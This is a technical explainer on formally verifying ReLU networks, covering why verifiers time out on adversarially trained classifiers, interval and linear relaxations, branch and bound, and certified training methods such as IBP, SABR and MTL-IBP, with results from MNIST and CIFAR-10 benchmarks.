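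Even a reliable monitor misses some failures, and how much this matters depends on how bad they could be. At one undetected failure in 5,000 tasks, a system that handles a million tasks a day would have about 200 a day. That may be tolerable if the worst outcome is a badly written email, but Christiano's argument concerns systems for which a single undetected failure could do irreversible damage.

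## Why verifiers fail on adversarially trained networks

A verifier can in principle prove that a network never violates an exact specification. Local robustness is such a specification, yet verifiers often run out of time on adversarially trained classifiers. In some of these cases, there may be counterexamples that attacks have missed. But verifiers also time out on safe networks because the weights make the proof very long, and adversarial training does little to prevent this.

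### Two cases for every unstable ReLU

A verifier can treat a ReLU as linear if it is on for every input in the set, or off for every input. An unstable ReLU is on for some inputs and off for others, so an exact verifier may have to consider both cases. Once the verifier has fixed every unstable ReLU as on or off, the whole network is linear, and finding the lowest margin is a linear program, which is easy to solve.

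However, U unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2ᵁ cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) sets out this arithmetic. Each ReLU that a verifier can show to be stable halves the maximum number of cases, so ten fewer unstable ReLUs reduce it by a factor of 1,024.

Practical verifiers avoid most of these cases. *Reluplex* extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs. It temporarily lets a neuron's output differ from max(0, z), corrects these errors one at a time, and splits a ReLU into two cases only when necessary. On the ACAS Xu networks, it could ignore many of the ReLUs, which shrank the search by an order of magnitude or more.

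But *Reluplex* also proves that verification is NP-complete. An efficient algorithm for any NP-complete problem would yield one for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows how a network can encode another problem from this group. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a formula such as "(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D)" true. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and each bracketed clause becomes four ReLUs. Each of the first three adds 1/3 to the output if its part of the clause is true, and the fourth subtracts 1/3 for every true part after the first. A clause therefore contributes 1/3 if it is true and nothing if it is false.

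With m clauses, the output reaches m/3 only if some choice makes every clause true. Soltanalian proves that inputs strictly between 0 and 1 cannot produce a higher output than inputs rounded to 0 or 1. So a verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below m/3 could also solve the logic problem quickly.

The problem remains hard for very simple networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves hardness for networks with one layer, and an expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends the result to networks that use only ReLUs. Under a standard assumption, Soltanalian's result still holds after small random changes to every weight, so the hardness does not depend on precise relationships between weights.

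But all of these results concern the hardest networks anyone could construct. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. NP-completeness also cannot explain why, with the same architecture, one training method produces networks that are harder to verify than another method does. That difference depends on how well a verifier can bound each network.

### Intervals, linear relaxations and splitting

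The small network from the earlier sections, with w = 1, shows how the main methods work:

f(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from −1 to 1

Its true lowest margin is 0.1, so it meets the specification f(x) > 0. Both ReLUs are unstable on this interval.

With interval bounds, the first ReLU takes inputs from −1 to 1 and outputs values from 0 to 1. The second takes inputs from −1.5 to 0.5 and outputs values from 0 to 0.5. The lowest network output consistent with these ranges is 0.1 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.4, which is too low to prove the specification. The bound is loose because it combines a first ReLU output of 0, which requires x ≤ 0, with a second ReLU output of 0.5, which requires x = 1.

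**Linear relaxations.** A linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. Qin and colleagues use a common version, which encloses an unstable ReLU in a triangle. If the ReLU's input z ranges from l to u, its output must be at least 0, at least z, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the straight line between the two ends of its graph. For the second ReLU, this line is 0.25(x + 1). The lower bound on the margin at each x is therefore:

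0.1 + max(0, x) − 0.25(x + 1)

This is lowest at x = 0, where it equals −0.15, which is much closer to the truth than −0.4 but still negative. At x = 0, the triangle allows the second ReLU to output 0.25, although its real output is 0.

**Branch and bound.** The verifier can now split the interval at x = 0.5, where the second ReLU switches on. In the lower half, the second ReLU is always off, so the margin is at least 0.1. In the upper half, both ReLUs are always on, and the first outputs at least 0.5 while the second outputs at most 0.5, so even interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the margin. The margin is positive in both halves, which proves the specification.

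The network is safe, but the amount of computation needed to prove it depends on the split and the relaxation. If the verifier had split at x = 0 instead, intervals would still give −0.4 for the upper half and would need another split, whereas the linear relaxation would finish the proof.

α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, applies the same ideas on a much larger scale. Ladner and colleagues describe how it computes linear bounds on graphics processors, adjusts the relaxation by gradient ascent to tighten them, and splits the problem when they are still too loose. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) introduced an efficient way to include the results of earlier splits in these bounds.

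### Why even a perfect attack would not help

Attacks on the small network lead to inputs at or below 0, where the margin is lowest. Both ReLUs are off there, so w has no effect on the output and the gradient with respect to w is zero. Adversarial training therefore leaves w alone. But w determines how hard the network is to verify:

| w | True lowest margin | Lower bound from intervals | Lower bound from linear relaxation |
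|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.15 |

All three networks are equally safe, and an attack that always found the worst input would give the same loss for each. Intervals can prove the specification only if w is below 0.2, and the linear relaxation only if w is below 0.4. The adversarial loss is no lower at these values than at w = 1.

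The one small exception is when w is exactly 1. An attack that starts above 0.5 then gets stuck on the flat piece, and a training step there lowers w slightly. But once w is below 1, the margin slopes down to the left everywhere above 0. With enough steps, attacks from any starting point then end at or below 0, and w stops changing long before it reaches 0.4.

Adversarially trained networks can be hard to verify even when the attacks are strong. Stronger attacks bring the adversarial loss closer to the true worst-case loss, but the verifier's upper bound can stay just as far above it.

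### How the bounds loosen in deeper networks

*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example of how interval arithmetic loses precision. The input x ranges from 0 to 1, and two neurons compute x + 2 and 2 − x. Their sum is always 4, but interval arithmetic adds the ranges 2 to 3 and 1 to 2, which gives a range of 3 to 5.

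Such errors can multiply over many layers. Suppose each layer replaces two numbers a and b with a + b and a − b, with constants added to keep every ReLU on. Two layers produce 2a and 2b, so the true ranges double, but the intervals become four times as wide. The overestimate doubles every two layers, so after 20 layers the intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

A linear relaxation makes no error on that network because all of the network's ReLUs are stable. The relaxation's errors come from unstable ReLUs and grow with the range of each ReLU's input. If the input ranges from −1 to 1, the triangle allows an output of up to 0.5 when the true output is 0. If the range is −2 to 2, it allows an output of up to 1. The next layer adds up the errors from all the neurons that feed into it. This widens the computed input ranges of that layer's ReLUs, so their triangles are larger and more of them appear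 unstable.

Xiao and colleagues measured how depth affects interval bounds in a small classifier of handwritten digits. They compared the average number of ReLUs that the bounds labelled unstable with the number found by an exact verifier. Both methods gave 61 in the first layer. The bounds gave 188 in the second layer, compared with the verifier's 185, and 70 in the third, compared with 32.

Tighter linear relaxations bring limited gains. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and Zhang (2019) unified many existing methods in one framework and computed the tightest bound it allows. In experiments that took more than 22 years of processor time, this bound did little to close the gap between what verifiers could prove and what PGD could break, for both standard and adversarially trained networks.

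This barrier applies to relaxations that replace each ReLU separately with a triangle. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it by relaxing each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds into it. But computing the tightest relaxation of a whole network is as hard as verifying the network exactly, so any fast method has to give up some precision.

### A controlled comparison on handwritten digits

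Xiao and colleagues tested how much a network's form matters for verification. They trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using adversarial training with ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then repeated the training with extra steps intended to make verification easier, adding one at a time. An exact verifier checked each network:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy | Unstable ReLUs per image | Average solving time |
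|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 99.17% | 95.04% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| + penalty on large weights | 99.00% | 95.25% | 82.17% | 505 | 22.0 s |
| + removal of tiny weights | 98.99% | 95.38% | 89.13% | 503 | 11.7 s |
| + removal of rarely needed ReLUs | 98.94% | 95.12% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| + penalty on unstable ReLUs | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.5 s |

The verifier had an hour per image for the network with adversarial training alone, and checked only the first 100 test images. It had two minutes per image for the other networks and checked all 10,000. With a sample of 100, the 19% could be off by about eight points in either direction, but an error of that size is far too small to explain the difference.

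The five networks were about equally robust to PGD, with accuracies between 95.0% and 95.4%, but they differed in how much the verifier could prove. For the first network, it proved 19 images robust, showed that four were not, and timed out on the other 77. For the last, it left only about five images in 10,000 undecided. It also found that at most 94.38% of images were robust for that network, so PGD had missed counterexamples for at least 0.75% of images.

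The penalty on large weights adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, which pushes many of them towards zero. Xiao and colleagues expected this to help by leaving fewer variables in the verifier's equations. But the number of unstable ReLUs also fell by two thirds, so both changes probably contributed to the improvement. The next step, setting weights below 0.001 to exactly zero, separates the two effects better, because it nearly halved the solving time while leaving the number of unstable ReLUs almost unchanged.

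To remove rarely needed ReLUs, the researchers replaced a neuron's output with zero if the neuron was on for fewer than 10% of the training images. If it was off for fewer than 10%, they replaced its ReLU with a linear function.

The last step targets unstable ReLUs directly. For each ReLU whose input has a lower bound l and an upper bound u, it adds this term to the loss:

−tanh(1 + u·l)

If a ReLU is unstable, the lower bound l on its input is negative and the upper bound u is positive, so their product is negative. The loss term rises towards 1 as the range extends further on both sides of zero, and it is close to −1 when both bounds are well on the same side. Training can therefore lower the loss by moving the whole range to one side of zero. The bounds are computed with interval arithmetic, which identifies every unstable ReLU but may also label some stable ones as unstable.

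This penalty made verification about 13 times as fast at ε = 0.1, eight times at 0.2 and four times at 0.3, and lowered standard accuracy by less than half a point at each ε. A stronger penalty made verification 65 times as fast but lowered accuracy by one point.

Adversarial training also has a weak tendency to make networks easier to verify. In a linear network, changing every input by up to ε can change the output by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so lowering the adversarial loss shrinks that sum. Xiao and colleagues saw a similar tendency in ReLU networks. But the first network in the table already had this advantage, and the verifier could still prove it robust on only 19% of the images.

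The same approach involved a larger tradeoff on photographs. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, the penalty on unstable ReLUs raised certified accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27%, but standard accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45% and accuracy under PGD from 31.28% to 26.78%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs. If so, verification is difficult partly because of the task, not only because of the training method.

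### What predicts a timeout

The number of unstable ReLUs is only a rough guide to how hard verification is. The last MNIST network had 101 per image, which allows about 2.5 × 10³⁰ combinations of active and inactive states, yet the verifier took only half a second on average. Xiao and colleagues found that some problems with few unstable ReLUs took a long time.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) reports that verifiers can now handle some networks with millions of parameters. To find out where verifiers fail, it introduces 225 verification problems designed so that the network is always robust, so a timeout cannot be due to a hidden counterexample.

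One of Troxell and colleagues' designs combines pairs of ReLUs of the form ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), with b > c. This difference is never negative, but a relaxation that treats the two ReLUs separately may give it a negative lower bound. The small network above has the same form, with s = x, b = 0 and c = −0.5. Troxell and colleagues built 46 much larger versions. Given ten minutes per network, each of the five verifiers they tested proved between 31 and 36 of them. Across all 225 problems, α,β-CROWN proved 193 and timed out on 32.

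The team then compared the timeouts with five measurements of each problem:

- **Lowest sampled margin:** how close the network comes to breaking the specification.
- **Interval gap:** how far the interval bound falls below that margin, relative to its size.
- **Unstable share:** the fraction of neurons that are unstable.
- **Local regions:** how many different slopes the margin has at sampled inputs.
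- **Effective gradient dimension:** roughly how many inputs the margin depends on. It is 1 if only one input matters and 100 if 100 inputs matter equally.

The measurements are most useful together. When the effective gradient dimension was small, the share of unstable ReLUs had little effect on the timeout rate, probably because a verifier can settle such problems by splitting along a few inputs.

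Different problems were hard for different reasons. In an existing benchmark of digit classifiers, 16 problems had interval gaps of at least 200,000, far above the rest, which suggests very loose bounds. In another benchmark, seven problems that at most two of the five verifiers could solve had effective dimensions above 1,000. Some of the team's own problems had almost no variation in slope, but verifiers still timed out on them as the interval gap grew.

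These are correlations, and most of the networks were built for the purpose rather than trained on data. Even so, the interval gap fits the account above. Adversarial training can raise the lowest margin, but its loss does not measure how far a relaxation's bound falls below that margin.

*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare et al., 2026) compares verification results by training method. Verifiers received up to 750,000 problems per network, based on ten images, and in each problem a chosen set of pixels could change to any value. The table shows the share of problems proved with each of two relaxations. DeepZ tracks some of the dependencies between neurons and is usually more precise than intervals.

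| Training | CIFAR-10: intervals / DeepZ | MNIST: intervals / DeepZ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.0% / 54.3% | 89.7% / 96.5% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 14.4% / 58.1% | 86.7% / 92.6% |
| Certified against changes to a patch of pixels (three networks) | 96.8–98.9% / 85.3–97.6% | 84.5–94.6% / 84.5–92.4% |
| Certified against several types of change (CURE) | 82.7% / 94.8% | 31.5% / 44.5% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training barely improved on standard training, but both relaxations proved more than 80% of the problems for every network with certified training. DeepZ's results suggest that many of the problems on which intervals failed were safe. On MNIST, however, the standard and PGD networks did about as well as those certified against patches, and the CURE network did far worse than any of them. The networks also varied in size, so this comparison is less controlled than the one by Xiao and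 colleagues.

Das and colleagues also measured which neurons stayed stable across many problems for the same image. When the same neurons stay stable, a verifier can sometimes reuse part of one proof for other problems. On CIFAR-10 with DeepZ, reuse covered 61% to 85% of the problems for the networks certified against patches, about 32% for the CURE network, 10% for the PGD network and none for the standard one. The standard and PGD networks had many consistently stable neurons in their early layers, but the verifier could still rarely reuse proofs there, so stability was not the only factor.

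### Adversarially trained networks that verifiers can handle

Almost any network becomes easy to verify if the perturbation radius ε is small enough. Changing every pixel by up to ε moves a first-layer neuron's input by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. As ε shrinks, fewer neurons have input ranges that include zero. Eventually every ReLU is stable and the network is linear on the whole input set.

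Simple changes to training can also be enough for a verifier to decide most images at moderate radii. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2/255, Xiao and colleagues trained a network adversarially and removed small weights and rarely needed ReLUs, but did not use the penalty on unstable ReLUs. The verifier certified 45.53% of the test images and found that at most 50.23% were robust, leaving less than 5% undecided.

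A more precise verifier can help without any change to the network. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) uses a relaxation that is much tighter than linear relaxations. In a test on ten images, with a limit on the overall size of the change instead of on each pixel, its lower bounds stayed close to the lowest margins PGD found, up to the radius at which PGD began to find counterexamples. The test was small, but it shows that one verifier can succeed on an adversarially trained network where another fails.

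### A report of 94% certification on CIFAR-10

The most striking counter-evidence comes from Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, who report that verifiers can certify PGD-trained networks on CIFAR-10 in up to 94% of cases, while networks trained with interval bounds do far worse. They conclude that adversarial training is the better choice for complex images. Their results, in percent of images verified, depend heavily on the radius:

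| Training | ε = 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82 | 55 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| PGD, trained at 8/255 | 94 | 90 | 80 | 67 | 58 |
| Interval bounds, trained at 2/255 | 78 | 51 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The 94% is for a radius of 0.001 (about 0.26/255), roughly an eighth of the smallest radius in the usual benchmarks. At that radius, the verifier certified 82% of images even for the network with standard training. Each figure comes from 512 test images. The sampling error for the 94% is about two points, so sample size is not the main concern.

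The 58% at 0.008, just above 2/255, would be much stronger evidence, but the percentages may leave out images that the network misclassifies. If the verifier certified the network as correct on 94% of all test images, the network must classify at least 94% of unaltered images correctly. The adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues, which used the same training radius, classified 87.3% correctly.

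The MNIST results in the same paper have a clearer problem. For the network trained with interval bounds, the share of verified images rises from 18% at ε = 0.01 to 78% at ε = 0.08. The true share of robust images cannot rise with ε, because a network that is robust to larger changes is also robust to smaller ones. Random differences between samples of 512 images are far too small to explain a 60-point gap.

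The comparison with interval training is also weak, because the interval-trained network was probably trained badly. It was trained for a radius of 2/255 but certifies 0% of images just above it, no better than standard training. Xiao and colleagues list two certified training methods from 2018 that had already certified 52% to 54% of CIFAR-10 images at or just below 2/255. These results undercut Deshmukh and colleagues' suggestion that interval bounds fail on CIFAR-10 because its images contain more pixel values than MNIST's. Other results for PGD training are also much lower, and CTBench, a benchmark of certified training methods, reports near-zero certified accuracy.

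## Certified training: optimising what the verifier can prove

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst input an attack finds, which does little to tighten a verifier's bounds. Certified training instead lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which a relaxation computes:

minimise over θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [ an upper bound on L(f_θ(x′), y) that holds for every x′ in S(x) ]

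As before, S(x) is the set of allowed inputs around x. If the upper bound on the cross-entropy loss is below log 2, the network classifies every input in S(x) correctly, which proves local robustness at x.

A low loss under attack guarantees much less, even for a small network. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten 8 that a small network still classified correctly under a PGD attack with 200 steps and ten restarts. An exhaustive search of the same input set found a version that the network classified as a 2.

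Training can lower the upper bound either by improving the network's outputs on the worst inputs, as adversarial training does, or by changing the weights so that the relaxation is tighter.

Certified training needs the gradient of the bound. A relaxation computes the bound from the weights using additions, multiplications and comparisons, so the software that differentiates an ordinary loss can also differentiate the bound. The computation must also be fast, because training repeats it for every example at every step. Branch and bound is far too slow for this, so certified training normally uses one relaxation without splitting.

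### The first methods

Several groups developed this idea in late 2017 and 2018. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, enclosed each unstable ReLU in a triangle, which turned finding the lowest margin into a linear program. Solving one for every image and every rival class would have taken too long. But each linear program has a dual problem, and any valid solution of the dual, even one that is not the best, gives a guaranteed bound on the original. Wong and Kolter picked a valid solution by a fixed rule and computed its bound in a single backward pass through a slightly modified network. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, they proved that no allowed change could raise the test error above 5.8%.

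Their bound can also screen new, unlabelled images for attacks. If the bound shows that the network gives the same answer everywhere within ε of an image, an attacker who altered that image by at most ε cannot have changed the answer, because the original is also within ε. The check flags all other images, which include every successful attack of this size and some harmless images.

At about the same time, Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks with a semidefinite relaxation that applied only to two-layer networks. According to Wong and Kolter, this method guaranteed an error of at most 35% on MNIST. Mirman and colleagues passed geometric shapes, including boxes, through the layers. Gowal and colleagues then showed that training with boxes, the loosest of these relaxations, could produce better networks than training with more precise ones if the boxes were introduced gradually.

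### Interval bounds, layer by layer

A box gives each neuron a lower limit l and an upper limit u. For a linear layer, it is convenient to use the centre of each range, μ = (l + u)/2, and its radius, r = (u − l)/2. If the layer has weights W and constants b, then:

new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W|r

Here |W| is W with every negative weight made positive. A weight's sign can flip a range but doesn't change its width, so only the size of the weight affects the radius. The new limits are the centre minus the radius and the centre plus the radius. A ReLU's output never decreases as its input rises, so its new limits are max(0, l) and max(0, u).

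For a classifier, the last step is to bound the margin s_y − sᵢ between the correct class and each rival. Subtracting the upper limit of sᵢ from the lower limit of s_y can give a needlessly loose bound. If a hidden neuron a ranges from 0 to 1, and the scores are s_y = a + 0.5 and sᵢ = a, the separate limits give 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, although the margin is always 0.5. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by subtracting one score's weights from the other's before computing the interval.

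If mᵢ is the resulting lower bound on the margin against class i, the certified loss is log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)). Gowal and colleagues combine it with the ordinary loss on the unaltered image:

κ · ordinary loss + (1 − κ) · certified loss

The weight κ balances fitting the data against meeting the specification. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network two more times. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 seconds with interval bounds and 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD. A later version of Wong and Kolter's method took two minutes.

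### Certified training on the small network

The network from the earlier sections shows what this kind of training changes:

f(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from −1 to 1

As before, intervals allow the first ReLU to output anything from 0 to 1 and the second anything from 0 to 0.5. If w is not negative, the output has centre 0.6 − 0.25w and radius 0.5 + 0.25w, so its lower limit is:

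0.1 − 0.5w

This bound falls by 0.5 for every unit of w, so certified training lowers w, which adversarial training leaves almost unchanged.

Suppose the correct outputs are those of the network with w = 1. Training minimises the sum of the average squared error over the interval and a penalty of max(0, 0.01 − (0.1 − 0.5w)), which is positive whenever the proven margin is below 0.01. At w = 1, the squared error is zero and the penalty is 0.41. The penalty has a gradient of 0.5, so training lowers w. The squared error's gradient opposes the penalty's as w falls, but never exceeds 0.035 during this descent. With a step size of 0.1, training reaches w = 0.18 after about 17 steps and stays near that value. A single interval pass then proves that f(x) is at least 0.01 on the whole interval.

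The true lowest margin is 0.1 both before and after training, so training has made the network easier to verify but no safer. The same change has made it less accurate. The correct function is flat at 0.6 above x = 0.5, but the trained network's output keeps rising and reaches 1.01 at x = 1.

This price depends on how the network is built. Two ReLUs placed one after the other can compute the correct function exactly:

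g(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x))

The inner ReLU ranges from 0 to 1, the outer one from 0 to 0.5, and the output from 0.1 to 0.6, which is its true range. So a network can have both the plateau and tight intervals, but training cannot turn f into g by adjusting w.

### Growing the radius from zero

In a deep network, interval bounds can be very wide at the start of training. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found that most linear layers widen the intervals by a factor of 10 to 100. Suppose the factor is only 10 and each ReLU layer halves the width. Seven linear layers with six ReLU layers between them then widen the intervals by 10⁷/2⁶, or about 156,000. Changing each pixel by up to 2/255 would leave each score uncertain by more than 1,200 in either direction.

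With bounds this loose, making the output nearly constant may be an easier way to lower the loss than learning the task. Gowal and colleagues therefore start with ε = 0, where the certified loss equals the ordinary loss, and increase ε slowly. For MNIST, they trained for 2,000 steps without any perturbation. Over the next 10,000 steps, they raised ε steadily to its full value and lowered κ from 1 to 0.5 or 0. They trained for another 48,000 steps with ε at its full value.

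The gradual increase was essential. On MNIST with ε = 0.4, networks trained without it reached at most 11.35% accuracy, the same as labelling every test image "1".

With the schedule, the networks adapted to the relaxation. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, intervals alone certified 91.79% of the test images, and an exact verifier with ten minutes per image certified 91.95%. The best earlier result in the comparison was 80.68%, from Xiao and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, intervals certified 31.56% and the exact verifier 32.04%. The gap was larger at 2/255, where the figures were 44.12% and 50.02%. Intervals are usually a poor way to verify a network, but they can be nearly exact when training has penalised their looseness.

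### Why tighter relaxations often train worse networks

In practice, training with tighter relaxations often gives lower certified accuracy. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) calls this a paradox, since a tighter relaxation should constrain the network less. In the small example, the linear relaxation works for any w below 0.4 instead of 0.2, so training with it could keep the output closer to the plateau.

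They compared five relaxations, using the same one for training and for certification. DeepZ and CROWN both enclose an unstable ReLU between two sloping lines, but choose the lower line differently. CROWN-IBP (R) uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output. The fifth relaxation, hBox, uses intervals for unstable ReLUs and exact linear formulas for everything else. To measure tightness, the researchers took a network with standard training and recorded what share of images each relaxation could certify as ε grew. The tightness score is the area under that curve, so higher is tighter. The table gives certified accuracy for convolutional networks on MNIST with ε = 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255:

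| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Does the bound jump? | Sensitivity to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | No | Low |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | Yes | Low |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | Yes | High |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | No | High |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Out of memory | Yes | High |

Intervals, the loosest relaxation, gave the best result on both datasets. Tighter relaxations sometimes did better. For example, CROWN-IBP (R) certified 41.1% and intervals 40.4% on a fully connected network for pictures of clothing. But none of the tighter relaxations beat intervals consistently.

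The cause must lie in the optimisation. hBox is provably tighter than intervals, so on the same network it can certify every image that intervals can. If training always found the best weights, hBox could never do worse than intervals. Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties that make good weights harder to find.

One is discontinuity, where the bound jumps after a tiny change in the weights. Suppose a network outputs ReLU(x + c) + 1 for x from −1 to 1. The true minimum of the output is 1 for every c up to 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by zero if its input range extends further below zero than above, and by its input, x + c, if the range extends further above. If c is slightly below zero, CROWN uses zero, and the lower bound on the output is 1. If c is slightly above zero, it uses x + c, which can be as low as −1 + c, so the bound on the output is c, which is almost 0. Just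 before the bound drops, its gradient is zero, so the gradient doesn't indicate that a drop is near.

The other property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. With intervals, the bound is piecewise linear in the first layer's weights. DeepZ's lines have slope u/(u − l), where both u and l depend on the weights. Later layers combine many such fractions, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials. For a network with three linear layers of 100 neurons each, these polynomials could have degree up to 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

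The table cannot separate the two causes, because the relaxations differ in several ways. Jovanović and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment by loosening interval bounds on the MNIST network. Widening every range by 2 at each end before each ReLU gave a certified accuracy of 73.4%. They then widened the ranges by amounts between 0 and 2 that jumped as the bounds changed. These bounds were tighter than the first, and with few jumps certified accuracy was higher, at 78.3%. As the jumps became more frequent, it fell to 68.0%, then 24.9%, and finally 11.3%, about what a network that always gives the same answer would score. This is good evidence that discontinuity can ruin training, though the jumps were artificial.

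The researchers tried to repair the tighter relaxations with many variants. Removing the jumps often made the bounds looser or more sensitive, and none of the variants trained a better network than intervals did.

### Mixing an attack with a bound

Intervals are easy to optimise, but they constrain the network more than safety requires. Newer methods therefore combine them with an attack. Müller and colleagues proposed SABR, which computes intervals for only a small part of the input set:

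1. Run PGD on the full set S(x) and take the worst input it finds.
2. Choose a smaller radius τ = λε, with λ between 0 and 1.
3. Move the attack's input towards x, just far enough for a box of radius τ around it to fit inside S(x).
4. Compute interval bounds on that box and adjust the weights to lower the resulting loss.

Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, ε is 2 and λ is 0.05, so τ is 0.1. If the attack raises the pixel to 102, SABR moves the centre of the box to 101.9, so it covers values from 101.8 to 102. With λ = 1, the box is the whole input set and SABR is ordinary interval training. As λ approaches zero, SABR becomes adversarial training.

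Müller and colleagues prove that if a layer's neurons are more often off than on, the intervals after a ReLU grow proportionally faster than the intervals before it. Shrinking the box therefore reduces the looseness of the bounds more than proportionally.

But the loss no longer covers the whole set. With λ = 0.05 and the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, the small box occupies about 10⁻³⁹⁹⁷ of the set's volume. If the attack fails to find the worst inputs, the box probably doesn't contain them.

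On the small network, an attack that starts at x = 0.3 moves left and stops at or slightly below 0. A box of radius 0.1 around that point lies far below 0.5, so the second neuron is off and the lower bound is 0.1 for any value of w. If w = 1, this helps, because training does not change the plateau. If w = 3, SABR computes the same loss of −0.1, although the network violates the specification above x = 0.8 and the true worst-case loss is 0.4.

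MTL-IBP, a method from 2024, keeps intervals for the full set but gives them a small weight. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, write its loss as:

(1 − α) · attack's loss + α · certified loss from intervals

For the small network with w = 3 and α = 0.01, the attack's loss is −0.1 and the interval loss is 1.4. The combined loss is 0.99 × (−0.1) + 0.01 × 1.4 = −0.085, again well below the true worst-case loss of 0.4. A negative upper bound on the worst-case loss would prove the specification, but the combined loss is not an upper bound, so its negative value does not prove it.

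Even so, a weight of 1% on the interval term can be enough to affect the result. The attack's loss has no gradient with respect to w, while the interval term contributes a gradient of 0.005, which is small but always pushes towards a network that is easier to verify.

The losses of SABR and MTL-IBP can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a verifier has to provide the proof after training. The verifier also has to be more precise than the intervals used in training.

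### CTBench

Published results for certified training are hard to compare, because researchers often used different verifiers and tuned their own methods more carefully than the older ones. Mao and colleagues built CTBench, a software library and benchmark, to correct this. They trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with each method, tuned the settings for all of them and fixed errors in earlier code. They then tried to certify each image with intervals, next with a linear relaxation, and finally with MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier. The time limit was 1,000 seconds per image. These are the results for four of the methods on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255:

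| Training | Standard accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Intervals (IBP) | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |

The same network reached a standard accuracy of 91.27% with standard training. PGD training kept most of that accuracy and gave the highest adversarial accuracy, but the verifier could not prove this robustness. Interval training left only 0.11% of images neither certified nor successfully attacked, but it lowered standard accuracy by more than 20 points. MTL-IBP recovered about half of that loss and raised certified accuracy 8.4 points above that of interval training.

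The "about 0%" for PGD is based on only the first ten images. Mao and colleagues gave the verifier 1,000 seconds for each, and it certified none of them. If 26% of all images were provable within that limit, all ten would fail about 5% of the time. The test alone therefore shows only that the provable share is probably below 26%.

Other evidence suggests that the share is much lower. Müller and colleagues computed interval bounds for CIFAR-10 networks at the same radius and found that 65.5% of the ReLUs were unstable after PGD training, compared with 1.18% after interval training and 3.67% with SABR. Intervals label some stable ReLUs as unstable, so 65.5% is probably too high, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Even a share of 26% would be less than half of what interval training achieved. The result is also specific to this network and recipe, since Xiao and colleagues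 did much better at the same radius by simplifying an adversarially trained network.

The benchmark also shows how much the newer methods rely on a precise verifier. For three of the networks in the table, Mao and colleagues report the certified accuracy that each kind of verifier achieves:

| Training | Intervals alone | Linear relaxation | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
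| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

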